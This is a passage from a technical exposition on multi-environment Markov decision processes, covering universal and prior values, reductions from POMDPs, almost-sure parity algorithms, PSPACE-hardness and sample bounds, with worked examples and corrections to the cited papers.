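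| Pure policy | Wins in e₁ | Wins in e₂ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always guess 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess the card drawn | 3/5 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Guess the other card | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A pure policy can guarantee a winning probability of at most 3/5. Guessing the card drawn wins more often in e₂ than in e₁, so the player can improve the guarantee by accepting a lower probability in e₂ to raise the one in e₁. Suppose they guess 1 after card 1, and after card 2 guess 1 with probability g. They then win with probability 3/5 + 2g/5 in e₁ and 3/4 · (1 − g) in e₂. Both probabilities equal 15/23, or about 0.652, when g = 3/23.

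No policy guarantees a winning probability of more than 15/23. Let g₁ and g₂ be the probabilities of guessing 1 after card 1 and after card 2. The player wins in e₁ with probability 3g₁/5 + 2g₂/5 and in e₂ with probability 1 − g₁/4 − 3g₂/4. If we weight the first probability by 15/23 and the second by 8/23, the g₂ terms cancel and the weighted average is (8 + 7g₁)/23, which is at most 15/23. The smaller of the two probabilities cannot exceed their weighted average, so the universal value is exactly 15/23.

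### Whether an MEMDP is a POMDP

Although an MEMDP translates directly into a POMDP, Chatterjee and colleagues argued in 2025 that the two models are incomparable. They say earlier work had suggested that MEMDPs are a special kind of POMDP. In an MEMDP the choice of environment is adversarial, which a POMDP cannot express, while in a POMDP new uncertainty can arise at any time and not only at the start. As evidence, they note that pure policies are sufficient in POMDPs, whereas Raskin and Sankur had shown that MEMDPs sometimes require randomised ones.

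A player can do all their randomising before the run by choosing a pure policy at random. Under a fixed prior, the success probability of the randomised policy is then an average over pure policies, and at least one of these does as well as the average. This argument does not hold when success is measured in the worst environment, because different pure policies fail in different environments. In the game with unequal decks, the optimal policy above amounts to choosing "always guess 1" with probability 3/23 and "guess the card drawn" with probability 20/23. It guarantees a success probability of 15/23, while the two pure policies alone guarantee only 0 and 3/5.

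Bordais and Raskin (2026) settle most of the disagreement by distinguishing MEMDPs with a prior from MEMDPs in the universal reading. A POMDP always has an initial belief, so an MEMDP with a prior is a special kind of POMDP, while an MEMDP in the universal reading is not. The 2025 paper, which Raskin also co-wrote, is correct for the worst-case semantics it uses, but its argument does not apply to the prior reading. The two readings give the same answer to questions about value 1.

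### The least favourable prior

The weights 15/23 and 8/23 that bounded the player's guarantee can also be read as a prior. Under this prior, no policy wins with an average probability above 15/23, so the prior value equals the universal value. More generally, Bordais and Raskin prove that for every parity objective, the universal value is the infimum of the prior values over all priors b.

In one direction, the universal value is at most the prior value for any b, because the worst case is never better than an average. The proof of the other direction uses a game in which the player chooses a policy, possibly at random, and the adversary chooses a distribution over environments. The proof has three steps.

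1. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved for games with finitely many choices on each side, extends to games in which only one side has finitely many. The adversary has |E| choices, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter. The player can guarantee as much by choosing first as by choosing after seeing the adversary's distribution.
2. If the player chooses first, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst environment, which gives the guarantee of the universal reading. If the adversary chooses first, the player faces a known prior, and mixing several policies gives no advantage over the best one. This gives the prior value.
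3. The player in this game draws a whole policy at random before the run, whereas a policy in an MEMDP randomises one action at a time. To complete the proof, an ordinary policy has to reproduce the effect of the mixture in every environment at once.

The third step is delicate because the player doesn't know the environment e. After each history, Bordais and Raskin weight each component policy by the probability that the mixture drew it, given that history. The ordinary policy then plays each action with the weighted average of the probabilities that the component policies assign to it. The probability of a history under a component policy is the product of that policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities δ_e. The transition probabilities are the same for all component policies, so they cancel when the weights are computed. The resulting policy therefore does not depend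 on e, and in every environment it gives each history the same probability as the mixture does.

In the game with unequal decks, the mixture picks "always guess 1" with probability 3/23 and "guess the card drawn" otherwise. Both components start by drawing a card, so the first card gives no evidence about which one was picked. After card 1, both guess 1, so the ordinary policy obtained from the mixture does too. After card 2, only "always guess 1" guesses 1, so the ordinary policy guesses 1 with probability 3/23.

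The prior value in this game depends on the weight x of e₁:

| Weight x on e₁ | Best policy on average | Prior value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5/17 | Always guess 2 | 1 − x |
| 5/17 to 15/23 | Guess the card drawn | 3/4 − 3x/20 |
| 15/23 to 1 | Always guess 1 | x |

The value falls until x = 15/23 and then rises, so its minimum is 15/23. The least favourable prior puts more weight on e₁, the environment in which the drawn card is a less reliable guide.

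Bordais and Raskin give different numbers for this example. Their published version gives a universal value of 2/3 and places the infimum at x = 5/9, while their preprint has x = 5/6. The prior value is 2/3 at x = 5/9, but it is still falling there, so the infimum is lower. At x = 5/6, the prior value is 5/6. This slip affects the example but not the theorem.

A policy that is optimal against the least favourable prior can still do badly in one of the environments. At x = 15/23, the two environments are equally likely after a card of type 2, so either guess is optimal on average. "Always guess 1" therefore wins with probability 15/23 under this prior, but it never wins in e₂. Of the policies that are optimal against this prior, only the one with g = 3/23 guarantees 15/23 in both environments.

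For a fixed policy, replacing the prior b by b′ changes the average success probability by at most ½ · Σ |b(e) − b′(e)|, because every success probability lies between 0 and 1. The same bound holds for the prior value, which is therefore continuous in b, and some prior attains the infimum. An algorithm can approximate the universal value by computing prior values on a fine enough grid of priors, which is how Bordais and Raskin solve the gap problem.

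### What no algorithm can do for POMDPs in general

The translation would solve most questions about MEMDPs if there were good algorithms for POMDPs, but many of the corresponding POMDP problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every input. For reachability, Chatterjee and colleagues report that almost-sure satisfaction is decidable and limit-sure satisfaction is undecidable. The table compares the known results for POMDPs with those for MEMDPs.

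| Problem | POMDPs in general | MEMDPs |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure reachability | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Almost-sure parity | undecidable | in PSPACE |
| Limit-sure reachability | undecidable | in PSPACE |
| Gap problem | undecidable, even for reachability | in EXPSPACE |

In POMDPs, almost-sure reachability is easier because, as in MEMDPs, the exact probabilities don't matter. A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ sets of possible states, so an algorithm can examine them all in exponential time. The exact probabilities do matter for limit-sure reachability and the gap problem, and there may be infinitely many beliefs.

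The difficulty already arises in blind MDPs, a very restricted kind of POMDP in which every state has the same observation. As *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) explains, blind MDPs are equivalent to probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a word and change state at random after each letter. A pure policy in a blind MDP is a sequence of actions, so choosing a good one amounts to finding a word that the automaton accepts with high probability. Since POMDPs include blind MDPs, the undecidability results for these automata also apply to POMDPs.

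As Fijalkow and colleagues recall, no algorithm can reliably distinguish POMDPs with a reachability value above 2/3 from those with a value below 1/3, so none can approximate the value even to within 1/10. The translation alone therefore gives no MEMDP algorithm for the problems in the last three rows of the table. Algorithms for these problems have to use the fact that the hidden part of the state never changes.

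### Entropy and hidden information

In an MEMDP, a player who has identified the environment knows it for the rest of the run, because the environment never changes. This would not hold in the duplicate-card game if somebody secretly swapped the two decks with probability 1/10 after each draw. The game would still be a POMDP, with the deck as the hidden part of the state, but a player who knew that the current deck was e₁ would be only 90 per cent sure of it after the next draw.

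Bordais and Raskin describe the difference in terms of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty from information theory. The entropy of a belief b is

H(b) = −Σ b(e) · log₂ b(e),

measured in bits, with terms of weight 0 left out. It is 0 if the player is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ |E|, if all environments are equally likely. In the game with secret swaps, the entropy can rise from 0 to 0.47 bits in a single step, whichever card comes up. In an MEMDP, the expected entropy after an action is never higher than the entropy before it, a property that Bordais and Raskin credit to work by Krishnendu Chatterjee, Martin Chmelík and others in 2020.

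The word "expected" is essential because the entropy can rise on a single run. In the original duplicate-card game with the prior (1/4, 3/4), the entropy starts at 0.81 bits. A card of type 1, which has probability 5/12, is evidence against what the player thought more likely. It moves the belief closer to even, to (2/5, 3/5), and raises the entropy to 0.97 bits. A card of type 2, which has probability 7/12, lowers the entropy to 0.59 bits. The expected entropy after the draw is therefore about 0.75 bits, which is less than the initial 0.81.

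Bordais and Raskin prove that a POMDP has this property if and only if a player who knows the current state can always determine the next state from the action and the next observation. They call such POMDPs Dirac-preserving, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its weight on one point.

One half of the proof starts with a player who knows the state and so has entropy 0. If the expected entropy cannot rise, it must still be 0 after the next observation. Entropy is never negative, so it is 0 for every observation that can occur, which means the player knows the next state.

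For the converse, Bordais and Raskin divide a belief update into two stages. The player first uses the new observation to revise the belief about the previous state. This does not raise the entropy on average, because evidence about a fixed quantity cannot increase the expected uncertainty about it. The player then replaces each possible previous state with its successor. Given the action and the observation, each previous state has only one successor, so this stage can merge possibilities but cannot split them, and merging never raises the entropy.

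This equivalence also makes the entropy property easy to test. Checking the definition directly would involve infinitely many beliefs, but an algorithm can check whether known states stay known in polynomial time by going through every combination of a state, an action and an observation.

### Turning other POMDPs into MEMDPs

The hidden part of the state in a Dirac-preserving POMDP may change during the run, as long as a player who knew where it started could keep track of it. For example, suppose a robot starts in cell 2 or cell 3 of a row of four cells, and the player doesn't know which. The actions "left" and "right" move the robot by one cell, except that "left" has no effect in cell 1 and "right" has none in cell 4. A lamp on the robot is lit only in cell 4.

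The robot's cell is hidden and changes, so this is not an MEMDP as it stands. The starting cell, however, stays fixed. Bordais and Raskin make each possible starting state an environment, here "started in 2" and "started in 3". A state of the new MEMDP is a tuple that records, for each possible start, where the robot would be now. At first this is (2, 3). After "right", the lamp is off if the robot started in 2 and on if it started in 3. The new state is (3, –) in the first case and (–, 4) in the second. The dash marks a start that the observation has excluded, so the move is a revealing transition.

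If the robot instead goes left twice, the tuple changes from (2, 3) to (1, 2) and then to (1, 1). The robot now knows that it is in cell 1, but it has learned nothing about where it started. If both starts were equally likely, the entropy of its belief about the current cell has fallen from 1 bit to 0, while its belief about the environment still has 1 bit of entropy.

The same construction works for every Dirac-preserving POMDP with a given initial belief, which becomes the prior. In environment s, the MEMDP produces each observation with the probability it has from the current state recorded for s, then updates all entries of the tuple together. The value of the POMDP equals the prior value of the MEMDP. A POMDP with n states may need up to (n + 1)ⁿ tuples, because each tuple has one entry for each possible start and each entry has n + 1 options. MEMDPs with a prior therefore cover all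 POMDPs in which entropy does not rise on average, but with an exponential increase in size.

The construction requires a visible objective, meaning that states with the same observation have the same priority. This does not restrict reachability objectives, because Fijalkow and colleagues redirect every transition that enters the target to a new sink with its own observation. The new observation does not help the player win. Once it appears, the run has already succeeded. Until then, the player learns from its absence that the run has not reached the target, but a player in the original model can assume this anyway, since they have already won if the assumption is wrong. The argument fails for general parity objectives, because a single visit to a state does not decide the outcome.

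Fijalkow and colleagues independently defined the same class of POMDPs, which they call posterior-deterministic. A POMDP can be viewed as an automaton whose letters are pairs of an action and an observation, with an arrow from q to q′ for each letter that makes the transition possible. The POMDP is posterior-deterministic if no state has two outgoing arrows with the same letter. Besides MEMDPs with a prior, the class includes quasi-deterministic POMDPs, in which actions have deterministic effects but observations are noisy.

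Another member is the episodic version of the Tiger problem, a textbook example that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra popularized in 1998. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The player can listen, which gives an unreliable hint, or open a door, which ends the game. The problem therefore has the same form as the duplicate-card game, with hints in place of draws and doors in place of guesses. In the original version, the game continues after the player opens a door, and the tiger moves behind a random door. The player then loses all knowledge of its position, so the original version is not posterior-deterministic.

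Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every posterior-deterministic POMDP to any desired precision. The algorithm explores the belief MDP forward from the initial belief and maintains lower and upper bounds on the value. It works directly on the POMDP, without first building the exponentially larger MEMDP, but it handles only reachability, whereas the construction of Bordais and Raskin also covers visible parity objectives.

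## Satisfying the objective with probability one in every environment

During a run of an MEMDP, the set of environments that are still possible can only shrink. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem for small sets of environments first and then use the answers for larger sets. With two environments, this takes only one step, because any revealing transition rules out one environment and leaves an ordinary MDP.

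### Reachability with two environments

Raskin and Sankur gave a polynomial-time algorithm for two environments in 2014. It starts by simplifying the model. After a revealing transition, the player knows the environment, and a standard MDP algorithm can determine whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1 from there. If so, the simplified model sends the transition to a sink called "win", and otherwise to a sink called "lose". The target states also count as winning sinks. The rest of the algorithm has three steps:

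1. For each environment separately, compute the states from which some policy reaches the target with probability 1. Keep the states that are in both sets.
2. Delete every action that can lead out of the remaining states in either environment. If a state has no actions left, delete it too, and continue until there is nothing more to delete.
3. In the restricted model, find a policy σ₁ that reaches the target with probability 1 in e₁ and a policy σ₂ that does so in e₂. Combine them, either by tossing a coin at every step to decide which one to follow or by alternating between them.

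Suppose the delivery robot has to make only one delivery, without a collision. The depot passes step 1 because the left road works in e₁ and the right road in e₂. Step 2 deletes the shortcut because it may end in a collision. "Always left" then wins in e₁ and "always right" in e₂. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip succeeds with probability 1/4 per trip in either environment, so it needs four trips on average. If it instead alternates roads, starting with the left, it needs three trips on average in e₁ and four in e₂.

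The combination works because, after step 2, no remaining action leads out of the restricted model in either environment, so the right policy can still win from any state the wrong one reaches. If n states remain, the right policy has a positive chance of reaching the target within n steps from any of them. A player who tosses a coin at every step to choose between the policies follows the right one n times in a row with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ. Each block of n steps therefore reaches the target with at least some fixed positive probability, so the probability that k blocks in a row all fail tends to 0 as k grows.

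The deletions are also necessary. Suppose that in e₁ a policy may visit a state from which no policy wins almost surely in e₂. If the run has not yet reached a sink, it has made no revealing transition, so the same history has positive probability in e₂. The policy then fails with positive probability in e₂.

### Why one pass is not enough

The printed algorithm runs steps 1 and 2 once and then checks only whether the starting state is winning in both restricted environments. However, the correctness proof relies on σ₁ and σ₂ winning from every remaining state. The following example shows the difference.

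| State and action | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s, action c | win or s, each 1/2 | s |
| s, action d | t | t |
| t, action a | win | lose |
| t, action b | t | win or t, each 1/2 |

Both s and t are winning in each environment taken alone, so step 1 keeps them. Step 2 deletes action a, which loses in e₂. From s, the player can still win in e₁ by repeating c, and in e₂ by playing d and then repeating b. A single pass therefore accepts s.

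Yet no policy wins almost surely from s. To win in e₂, the player must at some point give up on c and play d, say after n failed attempts. In e₁, these n failures have probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is small but positive, and the run is then at t. If the player ever plays a there, they lose in e₂. If they only play b, they stay at t forever in e₁. (Since n can be as large as the player likes, s is still limit-sure winning.)

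The remedy is to repeat steps 1 and 2 in the restricted model until every remaining state is winning in both environments. Once a is deleted, t is no longer winning in e₁, so the next pass removes t, and the pass after that removes s. Each additional pass removes at least one state, so the running time stays polynomial and Raskin and Sankur's theorem still holds.

### Any number of environments and parity objectives

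With three or more environments, a revealing transition may leave more than one possible environment. Solving an ordinary MDP is then no longer enough to decide between "win" and "lose", but an algorithm can call itself on the smaller MEMDP with the remaining environments. Chatterjee and colleagues base their 2025 algorithm for parity objectives on this recursion.

1. For each revealing transition (q, a, q′), let K be the set of environments in which it is possible. Run the whole algorithm on the MEMDP that has only the environments in K. If q′ is winning there, redirect the transition to a sink "win" with priority 0. Otherwise, redirect it to a sink "lose" with priority 1.
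2. For each environment alone, compute the states from which some policy satisfies the parity objective with probability 1. Let P be the intersection of these sets.
3. Let P′ be the set of states from which a policy can stay in P forever, whatever the environment and whatever happens by chance.
4. Delete all states outside P′ and all actions that can lead there in some environment. If P′ differs from the P′ of the previous round, go back to step 2. Otherwise, return P′ without the sink "win".

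The recursion ends because K is always smaller than E. With a single environment, there are no revealing transitions and the algorithm solves an ordinary MDP. After step 1, the model is in revealed form, meaning that every revealing transition leads to a sink. Redirecting these transitions is valid because a parity objective depends only on what happens infinitely often, so nothing before the revealing transition affects whether the run succeeds.

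Step 3 uses the union of the environments, an ordinary MDP in which an action can lead to any state it can lead to in at least one environment. The union gives the right answer for safety, where the sure and almost-sure grades coincide. For reachability and parity, a strategy can satisfy the objective with probability 1 in the union but not in every environment. In the example with s and t, repeating c reaches "win" with probability 1 in the union but never reaches it in e₂.

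For a safety objective, one safety computation on the union after step 1 replaces the entire loop, and Chatterjee and colleagues solve the problem in time O(|Q|² · |A| · 2^|E|).

### From one policy per environment to one policy for all

The loop stops at a set W of states such that, in every environment e, some policy σ_e wins almost surely from each state of W and uses only actions that keep the run in W in all environments. Chatterjee and colleagues prove in their central lemma that a single policy then wins almost surely in all environments from every state of W. This policy works without knowing the environment, even if the policies σ_e differ.

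For reachability, the player can alternate between the policies forever, because one visit to the target is enough. For parity, this can fail. Suppose two rooms have priority 2 and the corridor between them has priority 1. Going to either room and staying there satisfies the objective, but a player who keeps switching between the rooms crosses the corridor infinitely often and fails. The player must therefore eventually settle on one policy.

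Each σ_e can be pure and memoryless. In its own environment e, a run under σ_e settles with probability 1 in one of a few end components, and the least priority in each of them is even. Let n be the number of states in W. The combined policy goes through the environments in a fixed order, starting again at the beginning after the last one. For each e, it does the following:

- Play σ_e for n steps.
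- If the run is now in "win" or in an end component where σ_e can settle in e, play σ_e forever. Otherwise, move on to the next environment.

Let f be the true environment. The proof has to show that the player eventually settles on some policy and that this policy wins in f, even if it belongs to a different environment.

The player settles with probability 1. Each time the player starts a turn with σ_f, the run reaches "win" or an end component of σ_f within n steps with at least some fixed positive probability, so the probability that this fails every time is 0. The player may settle on another environment's policy first.

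Suppose the player settles on σ_e in an end component D, where e may differ from f. Every transition that σ_e can take inside D in environment e is also possible in f, because a transition that is impossible in f would be revealing and lead to a sink, from which the run could not return to the rest of D. However, f may allow additional transitions.

If f allows no transitions from D that are impossible in e, the run moves through all of D forever, and the least priority it visits infinitely often is even. If f does allow such transitions, they are revealing, so each leads to a sink. That sink must be "win", since σ_e never leaves W and "lose" is not in W. The run can reach one of these transitions from every state of D, so with probability 1 it eventually takes one and ends in "win". The policy therefore satisfies the objective in f in both cases, although the player may never find out that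 the environment is not e.

In the original model, the player follows this policy until a revealing transition occurs and then switches to the policy that the recursive call found for the smaller set of environments. The resulting policy is pure and has finite memory.

The algorithm also finds every winning state. Suppose the player leaves P with positive probability in some environment, reaching a state q′. By the definition of P, some environment f has no policy that wins almost surely from q′. If q′ is not a sink, the history up to q′ contains no revealing transition, so it also has positive probability in f, and the policy fails there. If q′ is a sink, the run has already failed. A winning policy therefore never leaves P, and the deletions remove only states and actions that it cannot use.

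### The algorithm at work

In the example with s and t, every revealing transition already leads to "win" or "lose", so step 1 changes nothing. The table below shows how the loop then runs, omitting the sink "win" because it belongs to every set.

| Round | Winning in e₁ alone | Winning in e₂ alone | P | P′ | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s, t | s, t | s, t | s, t | action a |
| 2 | s | s, t | s | s | state t, action d |
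| 3 | s | none | none | none | state s |
| 4 | none | none | none | none | nothing |

In the first round, P and P′ are equal, but the loop must not stop yet, because deleting a has changed which states can win. The pseudo-code of Chatterjee and colleagues correctly compares P′ with its value in the previous round. Their text gives the stopping condition as P = P′, which would end the loop after one round and wrongly accept s. The pseudo-code's test is sufficient because P′ always lies inside P, and P lies inside the previous P′. If the new P′ equals the old one, P equals both, so every remaining state wins in every environment without leaving the set, as the lemma requires.

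One more action reverses the outcome. Suppose the player can also go from t back to s in both environments. After the first round has deleted a, t is still winning in e₁, because the player can return to s and repeat c. The second round changes nothing, and the algorithm accepts both states. With "win", the set W has three states, so the combined policy switches every three steps:

- For e₁, it plays c at s and goes back to s from t.
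- For e₂, it plays d at s and b at t.

Starting from s, the strategy plays c three times, then d, b, b. It then returns to s and plays c twice, then d, b, b, and so on. After 60 steps, the probability that it has not yet won is about one in two million in e₁ and one in a million in e₂.

The missing-card game with three cards illustrates the recursion. Card 1 can be drawn in e₂ and e₃ but not in e₁, so after that draw the algorithm calls itself on {e₂, e₃}. There, card 2 can be drawn only in e₃ and card 3 only in e₂. Two further calls, each on a single environment, confirm that the player can then name the missing card, so both draws now lead to "win". In both e₂ and e₃, sampling from D therefore leads to "win" or to card 1, each with probability 1/2. The loop deletes the guesses because each can lose, but repeated sampling is enough to win. The same holds after a first draw of card 2 or card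 3, so every draw at the top level leads to "win", and the algorithm accepts D.

In the two-type duplicate-card game, the algorithm rejects D. D passes step 2 of the first round, but step 4 deletes both guesses, since each can lose in one of the environments. Sampling is the only action left, and it never wins, so the second round removes D.

### Why exact probabilities do not matter

The algorithm never uses the size of a positive probability. It identifies revealing transitions by comparing which transitions are possible, and the MDP computations in steps 2 and 3 need only the same information.

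Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if two environments allow the same transitions, any finite-memory policy that satisfies a parity objective with probability 1 in one also does so in the other. A finite-memory policy and an environment together form a finite Markov chain, whose states combine a state of the model with a state of the policy's memory. With probability 1, the run eventually enters a part of this chain that it can never leave and visits every state in that part infinitely often. The policy satisfies the objective with probability 1 if and only if the least priority is even in every such part that the run can reach. Whether this condition holds depends only on the chain's graph, which is the same for both environments.

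The restriction to finite memory is necessary. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 in e₁ and 1/4 in e₂, and a player wins by stopping. For k = 1, 2, 3, ..., the player makes 2ᵏ attempts of k tosses each, and stops after the first attempt in which all tosses are heads. In e₁, an attempt with k tosses succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so each group of 2ᵏ attempts contains one success on average, and the player stops with probability 1. In e₂, the average for group k is only 2⁻ᵏ, and the player never stops with probability about 0.34. This infinite-memory policy therefore wins almost surely in e₁ but not in e₂. Such policies do not change which states are winning, because finite-memory policies suffice for almost-sure parity.

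If several environments allow the same transitions, the algorithm can keep one of them and discard the rest. When experts agree on which transitions are possible in a system and disagree only about their probabilities, a single environment remains, and the problem is no harder than for an ordinary MDP.

### Running time and memory

The algorithm calls itself only on subsets of E, of which there are 2^|E|. If it stores the result for each subset, it has to process each only once. The loop has at most about |Q| rounds. Each round solves one parity problem per environment, which takes time proportional to |Q| times the number of transitions, and there are at most |Q|² · |A| transitions. Multiplying these factors gives the bound of Chatterjee and colleagues:

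O(|Q|⁴ · |E| · |A| · 2^|E|).

This bound is polynomial for a fixed number of environments, and the exponent of |Q| is 4 however many there are. Keeping only one environment from each group that allows the same transitions improves the bound when |E| is very large, because there are only 2^(|Q|²·|A|) different sets of possible transitions.

The factor 2^|E| is prohibitive when there are many environments. The missing-card game with a full deck has only 55 states, but any non-empty set of cards can remain as candidates, giving 2⁵² − 1 (about 4.5 quadrillion) subsets.

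Storing all the results also takes exponential memory. To stay within polynomial memory, the algorithm can discard each result after use and recompute it when needed. It then keeps only the current chain of nested calls, which has length at most |E|, and each call needs polynomial memory. Almost-sure parity is therefore in PSPACE. Van der Vegt and colleagues gave the first polynomial-memory algorithm in 2023, for reachability, with a memory bound of O(|Q|² · |A| · |E|²). Recomputing results takes more time, however. In the full missing-card game, the algorithm would go through more than 10⁶⁷ different orders in which the cards can appear.

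### The cost for LTL formulas

To solve an LTL objective, the algorithm runs on the product of the MEMDP with a deterministic parity automaton for the formula. Let m be the number of automaton states. The product has up to m · |Q| states and the same environments and actions as before. Each transition of the model appears at most m times, because the automaton's next state is determined by its current state and the label. The number of rounds, the number of states and the number of transitions each grow by a factor of at most m, so the total time is

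O(m³ · |Q|⁴ · |E| · |A| · 2^|E|).

In the worst case, m is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Cubing it only triples the exponent, so the running time is still doubly exponential in the formula, as it is for a single MDP with this method. Multiple environments add a separate factor that is exponential in |E| and does not depend on the formula. For a fixed formula, m is a constant, and the problem is in PSPACE, as it is for parity. The robot's formula G¬b ∧ GF a needs only three automaton states, so m³ is 27.

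### Why the problem is PSPACE-hard

Van der Vegt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time for an arbitrary number of environments, unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time. They translate any quantified Boolean formula into an MEMDP. Such a formula consists of true-or-false variables, each introduced by "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃), followed by a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is a disjunction of variables and negated variables. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

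Their example is

∀x ∃y [(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)],

which says that for every value of x, some value of y makes both clauses true. The formula is true, because y can always take the opposite value to x. The MEMDP has one environment per clause. Chance picks the value of x, the player picks the value of y, and the run reaches the target W as soon as the clause of the current environment holds. If the clause is still false after the last variable, the run ends in the losing sink F.

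| State and action | e₁, for x ∨ y | e₂, for ¬x ∨ ¬y |
|---|---|---|
| x, any action | "x true" or "x false", each 1/2 | "x true" or "x false", each 1/2 |
| "x true", any action | W | y |
| "x false", any action | y | W |
| y, choose true | "y true" | "y true" |
| y, choose false | "y false" | "y false" |
| "y true", any action | W | F |
| "y false", any action | F | W |

If x is true and the run continues to y, the environment must be e₂, and the player wins by making y false. If x is false and the run continues, the environment must be e₁, and the player wins by making y true. This policy wins with probability 1 in both environments.

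For ∃y ∀x with the same clauses, the player must choose y before chance picks x. If the player makes y true, they lose in e₂ whenever chance makes x true. If they make y false, they lose in e₁ whenever chance makes x false. So no policy wins almost surely, which is consistent with the formula being false.

The translation works for every formula because each combination of values for the ∀ variables has positive probability. To win almost surely in every environment, the player must choose values for the ∃ variables so that every clause holds whatever values the ∀ variables take, and each choice can depend only on the variables that came before. A policy that does this exists exactly when the formula is true. Randomising does not help, because a random choice only adds outcomes that must also avoid F. The model has no cycles apart from the sinks, so reaching W almost surely is the same as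 never reaching F.

The translation takes polynomial time. For example, a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes an MEMDP with 302 states and 400 environments. All transition probabilities are 1 or 1/2. Suilen notes that the construction also works for safety with minor changes. Since reachability is a special case of Büchi, co-Büchi, parity and Rabin objectives, all of these are PSPACE-hard too.

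If the policy only has to succeed with positive probability in every environment, the problem is no harder for MEMDPs than for MDPs. Suilen proves this by showing that each environment can be solved separately. The player can pick one environment at random before the run and follow its policy throughout. With |E| environments, the pick is right with probability 1/|E|, so the probability of success is positive in each. The theorem holds by this argument, but the proof in the paper instead mixes the policies at every step, which can fail. For example, if staying safe requires always playing a in e₁ and always playing b in e₂, a player who keeps mixing eventually plays the wrong action with probability 1.

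### The first algorithm for Rabin objectives

Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024) were the first to show that almost-sure Rabin objectives, and therefore parity objectives, can be decided in PSPACE for any number of environments. Their algorithm extends the recursion that van der Vegt and colleagues had used for reachability. It starts from a proof that a player who may randomise needs to remember only their current knowledge.

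For each set J of environments, the algorithm builds a local model of what can happen while the knowledge remains J. Every transition (q, a, q′) that would shrink the knowledge leads to its own sink, called a frontier state. A recursive call on the smaller set determines whether this frontier state is winning. There are at most |Q|² · |A| frontier states, so the local model has polynomial size.

A Rabin objective offers several ways to succeed, one for each pair of sets (E_j, F_j). In an ordinary MDP, the usual method first finds, for each pair, the states from which a policy can avoid E_j from then on and visit F_j infinitely often, with probability 1. It then checks whether a policy can almost surely reach one of the states found for any of the pairs. Suilen gives an example in which this method fails when applied directly to an MEMDP with the knowledge added to the states.

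In the example, the only action at s₁ leads back to s₁ in e₁. In e₂, it leads to s₁ or to a sink s₂, each with probability 1/2. A run succeeds if it eventually stays in s₁ forever or in s₂ forever, with one Rabin pair for each case. The player wins almost surely in both environments, by the first pair in e₁ and by the second in e₂. The usual method nevertheless rejects s₁, which does not qualify for the first pair because the run may leave it in e₂. Only s₂ qualifies, for the second pair, and the run never reaches s₂ in e₁.

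The local models solve this problem. The transition from s₁ to s₂ is revealing, so it leads to a frontier state, which the recursive call marks as winning. The algorithm then counts reaching a winning frontier state as success for every pair. State s₁ now qualifies for the first pair because the run either stays there forever or reaches a winning frontier state.

To find the states that qualify for a pair, the algorithm first deletes the states in E_j, so that only the Büchi objective of visiting F_j infinitely often remains. It then turns this into a reachability objective by sending the run to a new target with probability 1/2 whenever it enters F_j. A policy reaches the target almost surely if and only if it visits F_j infinitely often almost surely. Finally, the algorithm solves the reachability problem by repeatedly deleting states that are losing in some environment.

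Chatterjee and colleagues call their 2025 algorithm a "conceptually simple alternative". It keeps the same recursion but replaces all the frontier states with two sinks. It gives the whole parity objective to an ordinary MDP solver, one environment at a time, and repeats the deletions around these calls, without breaking the objective into pairs or converting it into reachability. The central lemma then provides a pure policy, whereas the 2024 construction randomises. The same loop can handle Rabin objectives directly if the solver does, because ordinary MDPs also have pure memoryless optimal policies for them.

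Suilen's 2024 time bound is (|Q|² · |A|)^|E| times a polynomial, which the paper calls conservative. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 environments, the exponential factor is about 10²³, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in the 2025 paper's bound. Most of this gap arises because the 2024 analysis assumes that the algorithm recomputes the result for a set of environments each time it is needed, while the 2025 analysis assumes that the algorithm stores every result. The earlier algorithm could store them too.

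## Coming arbitrarily close to probability one

The almost-sure algorithm rejects the duplicate-card game because no number of draws rules out either deck. A player who accepts a small chance of error can still treat an environment as impossible once the history has become very unlikely in it. The two ways to collect such evidence are to sample a distinguishing pair repeatedly and to stay in a region that the run would almost surely have left in one of the environments.

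### Sampling inside a common end component

Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate sampling with a model of four states, where q₃ is the target and q₄ is a losing sink.

| State and action | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| q₁, any action | q₁ with probability 2/3, q₂ with 1/3 | q₁ with probability 1/3, q₂ with 2/3 |
| q₂, action c | q₁ | q₁ |
| q₂, action a | q₃ | q₄ |
| q₂, action b | q₄ | q₃ |

With action c, the states q₁ and q₂ form a common end component, so the player can stay there as long as they like in either environment. Each visit to q₁ works like a draw from the two-type deck. The player counts how often the run goes from q₁ back to q₁ and how often it moves to q₂. If returns to q₁ are more frequent, the player chooses a at the next visit to q₂. Otherwise, the player chooses b.

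The paper's text compares the total numbers of visits to q₁ and q₂ instead, which does not work. The run enters q₂ only from q₁, and c always leads back to q₁, so the run visits q₁ more often than q₂ in both environments. On average, it visits q₁ 3 times per visit to q₂ in e₁ and 1.5 times in e₂.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose the player samples the pair (q, a) N times and counts how often the next state is q′. The probability of q′ is d₁ in e₁ and d₂ = d₁ + η in e₂. The player decides that the environment is e₁ if the observed frequency is below the midpoint d₁ + η/2, and e₂ otherwise.

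In a fixed environment, the samples are independent, however the run returns to q between them. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies. It states that the count exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/N), and the same bound holds for falling short. In e₁, the player decides wrongly only if the count exceeds N·d₁ by at least t = Nη/2. The probability of this is at most

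exp(−2(Nη/2)²/N) = exp(−Nη²/2),

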